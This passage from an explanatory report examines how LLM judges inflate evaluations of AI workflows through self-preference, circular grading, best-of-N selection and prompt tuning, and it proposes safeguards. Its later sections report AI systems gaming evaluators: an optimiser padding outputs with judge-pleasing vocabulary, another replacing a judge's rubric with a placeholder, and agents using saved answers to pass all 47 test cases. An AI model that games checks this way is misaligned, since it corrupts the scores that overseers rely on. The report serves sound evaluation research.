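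The best evidence that style contributes to the bias comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, keeping the content. With an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. More than half of the bias disappeared, so style probably causes much of it, at least in these older models. Some of the rest may come from models repeating their own errors when they judge. For example, a model that misreads a clause when it writes a summary may misread it again when it checks the summary, and changing the style would not prevent that.

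### What self-preference does to each baseline

If one model runs the workflow, generates the direct output and grades both, it may favour both about equally. For example, the judge might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 on its own model's summaries, but the usual 0.9 and 0.7 on the expert's.

| | Direct generation | Workflow | Expert | Lift | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
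| True scores | 58.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 8.0 points | 40% |
| Even-handed judge, raw scores | 64.8% | 69.6% | 76.8% | 4.8 points | 40% |
| Self-preferring judge, raw scores | 69.8% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 4.8 points | 69% |
| Self-preferring judge, corrected with labels from its own model's summaries | 58.0% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 8.0 points | 69% |

Self-preference adds 5 points to both machine scores, so it cancels in the lift but shrinks the expert's raw lead over the workflow from 7.2 points to 2.2. Correcting the scores with labels from the model's own summaries restores the lift but lowers the expert's score by more than 8 points. The gap-closed metric is wrong with both raw and corrected scores because its denominator is the distance from direct generation to the expert.

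The judge's bias is unlikely to cancel completely in practice. Revision changes a text's length and style, and a workflow that revises until a judge approves tends to keep the faults that judge misses. If the workflow also uses a second model family for some steps, its output may be less familiar to the judge than direct output, and self-preference would then make a real lift look smaller. None of the self-preference studies above compared workflow output with direct output from the same model, so they don't show how much of the bias usually cancels. A builder can still treat the lift the judge measures as less exposed to self-preference than the judge's comparison with people.

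### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from another family. Using a different model from the same family may not be enough, since GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to overlook failures in code from gpt-oss-120b, which is in its family, as in code from other families. But a judge from another family can still be biased. Ng and colleagues compared four judges on the same complaint conversations, after putting their scores on a common scale. All four were also among the agents tested, and each scored its own conversations 0.09 to 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other three judges did. Llama 3.3 70B also scored GPT-5's conversations 0.22 standard deviations lower than the others did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored Qwen3-32B's 0.19 lower. The agents' ranking still stayed broadly the same across judges. A judge from another family is therefore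 often enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to measure an improvement of a few points.

A panel of judges dilutes the preferences of any one member. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of judges from five families cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically clear. Voting can't remove errors that the judges share. Pombal and colleagues found that on requirements every system had failed, the judges agreed more than chance would predict, which means they tended to pass the same bad outputs. The paper's regression doesn't support its claim that panels help mainly because their members are accurate. It measures the self-preference of individual judges, not of the panel, and finds more of it among accurate judges. The larger problem for the dual baseline is that every member of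 the panel is a language model. If they all prefer the way models write, the expert will lose votes from all of them.

Length control estimates how much a judge's preference depends on the difference in length, then predicts the verdict the judge would give if both texts were equally long. It doesn't correct any other bias. It can also remove credit for real quality, since a summary that includes a finding the other omitted will usually be longer.

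Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

A more ambitious approach uses human preferences to correct many biases at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) searches for kinds of comparison on which a judge's stated confidence is systematically wrong, then adjusts the confidence for each kind. On five datasets, this cut the median error linked to position by about 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. None of the alternatives tested, including length control and swapping the order of the answers, cut these errors by more than 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. The method works best with many labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons and 13.4% on one of 709. The method may also leave errors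 uncorrected for kinds of text missing from the calibration data, so a correction learned only from model outputs may not work for an expert's writing.

Human labels on a random sample of outputs from each source let PPI correct the judge's average error for that source, whether the error comes from style, length, self-preference or an unknown cause. The correction applies only to the average, so the judge may still be too lenient on contracts and too harsh on invoices. The corrected scores also reflect the human graders' own preferences, and a new version of the workflow needs new labels.

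None of the 200 labels the company plans to collect are for the expert's summaries, so the company can use them to correct the lift but not to measure the judge's error on human writing. The results table should leave out the judge's score for the expert unless people also grade some of the expert's summaries.

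## Evaluators that are also part of the workflow

If the company used its workflow's critic as the judge, nearly every summary would pass, because the workflow keeps revising until the critic finds no more faults. This is circular evaluation, which means grading a system with the same evaluator it used to choose or revise its output, or with a closely related one.

Suppose the workflow writes up to eight drafts and returns the first one the judge accepts. Each draft has a 58% chance of being acceptable, and the judge has its usual sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. The judge accepts 64.8% of drafts, so the workflow almost always produces an accepted draft within eight tries, and the same judge scores it at nearly 100%. Only 0.522/0.648, or 81%, of the accepted drafts are acceptable. The expert's true score is 78%, and the judge scores the expert at 76.8%, so the workflow appears to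 lead the expert by 23 points when its true lead is 3.

Correcting the workflow's score with the judge's error rates on ordinary drafts gives (1 − 0.3)/0.6, or 117%. Those rates don't apply to the final summaries, because the judge accepts all of them, good or bad. For the same reason, its verdicts can't add information to a small set of human labels. The 81% is also optimistic, since drafts of the same document tend to share faults.

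### Four forms of circularity

The table runs roughly from the most severe form to the least.

| Form | How the judge's errors reach the result |
|---|---|
| The final judge also selects among drafts | The workflow returns drafts that the judge overrates |
| The final judge shares a model or rubric with the internal critic | The critic leaves in the faults that the judge also misses |
| Developers tune prompts against the judge | Developers keep prompts whose outputs the judge overrates |
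| A model writes the reference answers | Outputs that repeat the reference's mistakes earn credit |

Only the first two strictly fit the definition. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) use "circularity" for any leak of the evaluation signal into the system, including through tuning. Nobody has measured all four forms on one task, and which form inflates scores most can change. For example, months of tuning against twenty documents could inflate a score more than one choice between two drafts.

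*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) points out that circularity can arise by accident when a system and its evaluator use the same model or similar prompts.

### The best of eight drafts

The same effect appears when a judge gives scores instead of verdicts. Let a draft's true quality be T and the judge's score be T + E, where E is the judge's error. T and E are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The workflow writes eight drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.

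1. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen draft therefore scores about 1.42 × 1.41, or 2.0.
3. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score. The draft's true quality is about 1.0, and the other 1.0 is error.

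The judge's scores show a gain of 2.0 standard deviations of true quality, twice the real gain. Even if the eight drafts had been equally good, the scores would have shown a false gain of 1.4. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang (2026) give a general formula for its size in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

Direct generation produces one draft, which isn't selected for its score. The judge's errors on these drafts average out to zero, so on average it overrates only the workflow. Giving direct generation eight samples and the same selector would make the lift fairer, but both systems' scores would still be inflated compared with the expert's.

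The real gain may also be smaller than 1.0. In this example, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.71, so selection captures 71% of a perfect judge's gain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on choosing the best of four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices captured only 21% of the possible gain. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. With a judge at that level, the real gain from eight drafts would be about 0.4.

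### Changing the judge

Having a second judge grade the chosen draft removes only part of the false gain if the two judges' errors are correlated. The true gain here is 1.0, and the first judge's error on the chosen draft also averages 1.0. If the second judge's errors have the same spread as the first's and correlate with them at 0.6, its error on that draft averages 0.6. The measured gain is then 1.6, so changing the judge has removed 40% of the false gain. With a second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's, the measured gain would be the correct 1.0.

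The 0.6 is an assumption, but models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The inflation was greatest for models from the judge's own provider or family.

A panel that chooses the draft can't remove shared errors either. If its members' errors correlate at 0.6, even an infinitely large panel would show a gain of 1.8 when the real gain is 1.1. In a more extreme case from *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones.

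Two judges can also miss the same errors because neither sees the source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without access to the source material guided repairs to a system's output. The repairs made the system worse on two of three collections and made no clear difference on the third. Using more capable judges did not make up for the missing material. A final judge without the source would probably miss the same damage, so the company's judge should read the forty-page report as well as the summary.

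### The dispute over TREC 2024

The best-documented case comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems. In one 2024 task, each system ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries. People have traditionally graded such passages for relevance, but the organisers also used UMBRELA, which has a language model assign the grades.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) compared how UMBRELA's grades and fully manual grades ranked the systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that both sets of grades put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.89, and they concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments". Agreement did not clearly improve when people worked with the model's help.

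Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They first dropped the 15 weakest systems, which any evaluator could tell from the rest, and tau fell to 0.84. They then simulated every system adopting the evaluator by sorting each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades. They scored the new rankings twice, once with those grades and once with human ones.

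| Systems compared | Tau, original rankings | Tau, after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

A tau of −0.40 among five systems means that UMBRELA and the human graders disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. That figure is based on only ten pairs, only 27 queries had full human grades, and Clarke and Dietz give no error bars. Agreement among the leading systems was also weak before the re-ranking, and in the top 20 it fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. Re-ranking every system with the same grades probably also makes the systems more alike, which would lower tau even with a sound evaluator.

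The scores are clearer evidence. After re-ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Upadhyay and colleagues had found that people grade more strictly, which may account for some of the gap. Most of it probably comes from the procedure, since sorting passages by a set of grades and then scoring them with the same grades is bound to give a nearly perfect result.

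Re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved the systems under human grades, so a search developer would be right to adopt it. However, UMBRELA would then be useless for measuring the improvement.

The 2024 task also included a real attempt to exploit the evaluator. One team pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt from an earlier paper. Imitating the evaluator in this way was enough to gain an advantage, since the team's entry placed fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human grading.

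Few of the 2024 entries contained anything like UMBRELA, so the result of Upadhyay and colleagues supports automatic grading for systems without an internal evaluator. A draft, critique and revise workflow has an internal evaluator by design, and Clarke and Dietz give good reason not to extend the result to such workflows.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found a similar bias when the ranker and the judge were different models. On queries from TREC 2019, a ranker built on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747 under human grades, while a ranking made by sorting passages by those same grades scored 0.892. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, the order reversed, and the ranker scored 0.947 against 0.864 for the human-based ranking. Even a ranker built on T5, a much older model, scored 0.916 with this judge. The 0.892 is too high because the same human grades both produced and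 scored that ranking, but this doesn't explain why the judge preferred the model-based rankers. A preference for model-written prose is an unlikely cause, since the judge didn't favor passages that a model had rewritten.

### Tuning against the evaluator

When a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will also be too high. Hu and Tang measured this in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small test set. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

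Those tasks had answer keys, so the inflation came from luck with the items, not from a judge's errors. With a judge, a prompt can also score higher by exploiting the judge's habits. Wahi describes an optimiser that rewrote the instructions of an agent reviewing contracts for policy violations. The new instructions made the agent open every explanation with vocabulary the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding violations.

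Fresh test cases don't reveal whether a gain comes from fitting the prompt to the judge if the same judge grades them. In Wahi's largest test, the optimiser worked on 81 contract cases and never saw another 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, which is good evidence that the optimiser hadn't memorised cases. But a model judge decided whether each output passed, so a prompt fitted to that judge would have done equally well on both groups.

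In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, around its evaluator. This model-based evaluator checks whether each citation supports its sentence and how many of a set of questions the report answers. Human assessors had written 10 to 20 questions, with answers, for each of 19 report topics. When Crucible ran its sentences through the evaluator's citation prompt and deleted those that failed, its citation score rose by 18% to 20%. When it also received the human-written questions, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure.

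The second result comes from simulating a complete leak, so it doesn't show how many of the questions a system could guess. The gains also reflected some real improvement. When the researchers compared two of the reports themselves, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, but one researcher found the citations in the filtered report more trustworthy.

A later result shows how such an evaluator stops being useful. On a 2025 TREC task with automatic grading, citation filtering raised the score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the team's approaches scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On another 2025 task, where people checked the citations, the team's approaches scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a developer can't use an evaluator to choose between versions if it gives them all about 0.98.

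### References written by a model

Some judges grade an output by comparing it with a reference answer, and a builder who doesn't have one may ask a model to write it. If the model's reference summary leaves out an important finding, a workflow built on the same model will often leave it out too, without losing marks. An expert who includes the finding gets no credit for it and may lose marks for adding material. As with self-preference, this probably distorts the comparison with the expert more than the lift over direct generation.

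PROTEA, a Sony tool for improving workflows, routinely generates references (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026). It works backwards from the correct final answer, using a model to write what each earlier step should have produced. If no correct final answer is available, it can generate a substitute. A model then scores each step against its reference and suggests how to change the prompt. Few teams write references for every step, so the generated ones are useful for finding where a workflow goes wrong.

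How much we can trust the results depends on whether people or a model supplied the reference answers. In one case study, accuracy on document inspection, measured against human labels, rose from 64.3% to 83.9%. Generated references can't have directly inflated that gain, but some of it may be overfitting if the developers refined the prompts on the same documents.

The automatic test is weaker evidence. On five small workflows, the tool rewrote prompts for three rounds, and its own evaluator scored the results. Kawamura and colleagues compared the best score with the average of three runs without rewriting, and four of the five workflows gained between 0.18 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging by how much the runs without rewriting varied, taking the best of three would add less than 0.1 by chance. But the evaluator had also provided feedback for the rewrites, so a higher score may only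 show that the prompts followed that feedback.

Wahi acknowledges that a model supplied most of the reference scores in his code benchmark. His judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of a small tuning set but on only 51.9% of the full benchmark. Even the lower figure mostly measures agreement between two models from the same family.

### Safeguards

Human labels are the strongest safeguard, as long as people grade the workflow's final outputs and nobody uses those grades to choose a draft or a prompt. The company should freeze the workflow before drawing its random sample of documents. If it changes the workflow in response to the grades, those documents become tuning data, and the next version needs a new sample. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the first and the current instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were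 still off by about 6 points.

Graders shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer tended to adopt it, even when it was clearly wrong. They also suggest planting some false labels to test whether graders are still paying attention.

Hiding the evaluator from developers limits how much they can tune the workflow to it. At the company, one person could hold the judge's prompt and the test documents and run the evaluation once, at the end. Hiding the prompt isn't enough if developers see a new score after every change, since they can raise the score by trial and error. It also fails if the workflow uses a good imitation of the judge, as the entry that placed fifth at TREC shows. The judge should therefore differ from the workflow's critic in more than its wording. In a test with a version of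 Crucible's attack, *DoGMaTiQ* withstood circularity by tying its questions to source documents and using a different model family.

Persuasive prose cannot change the result of a check that a program runs. In Wahi's system, a failed mechanical check blocks a prompt change even if the reviewing model approves it. Over about 50 rounds, the automatic gates blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these, which then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. In some test suites, though, a model judge determines that pass rate.

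Code can also reward the wrong thing. In an early version of the system, an optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning scores, and the program filled in a 3 for each missing one. Because 3 was close to the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the broken prompt ranked best. In another test, agents found saved answers in their working folder and passed all 47 cases, but the pass rate in a sealed environment was 68.1%. Wahi now includes cases that agents can't pass without cheating, so that a perfect score indicates a leak.

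Disclosure lets readers see which kind of circularity may have affected a score, although it doesn't correct the score. *LLJ Cards* (2026) proposes standard forms for reporting how an evaluator used and validated a judge. A workflow report should name the model and version used for each step and for the judge, and include any prompt or rubric text they share. It should also state who or what wrote the references, which documents the developers used for tuning, and how many versions they scored before choosing one.

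Publishing the prompts and test questions conflicts with keeping them secret, because it helps the next developer fit a system to them. Dietz, Li and colleagues stress this risk. The company can resolve the conflict by publishing the material after the evaluation and replacing it before the next one.
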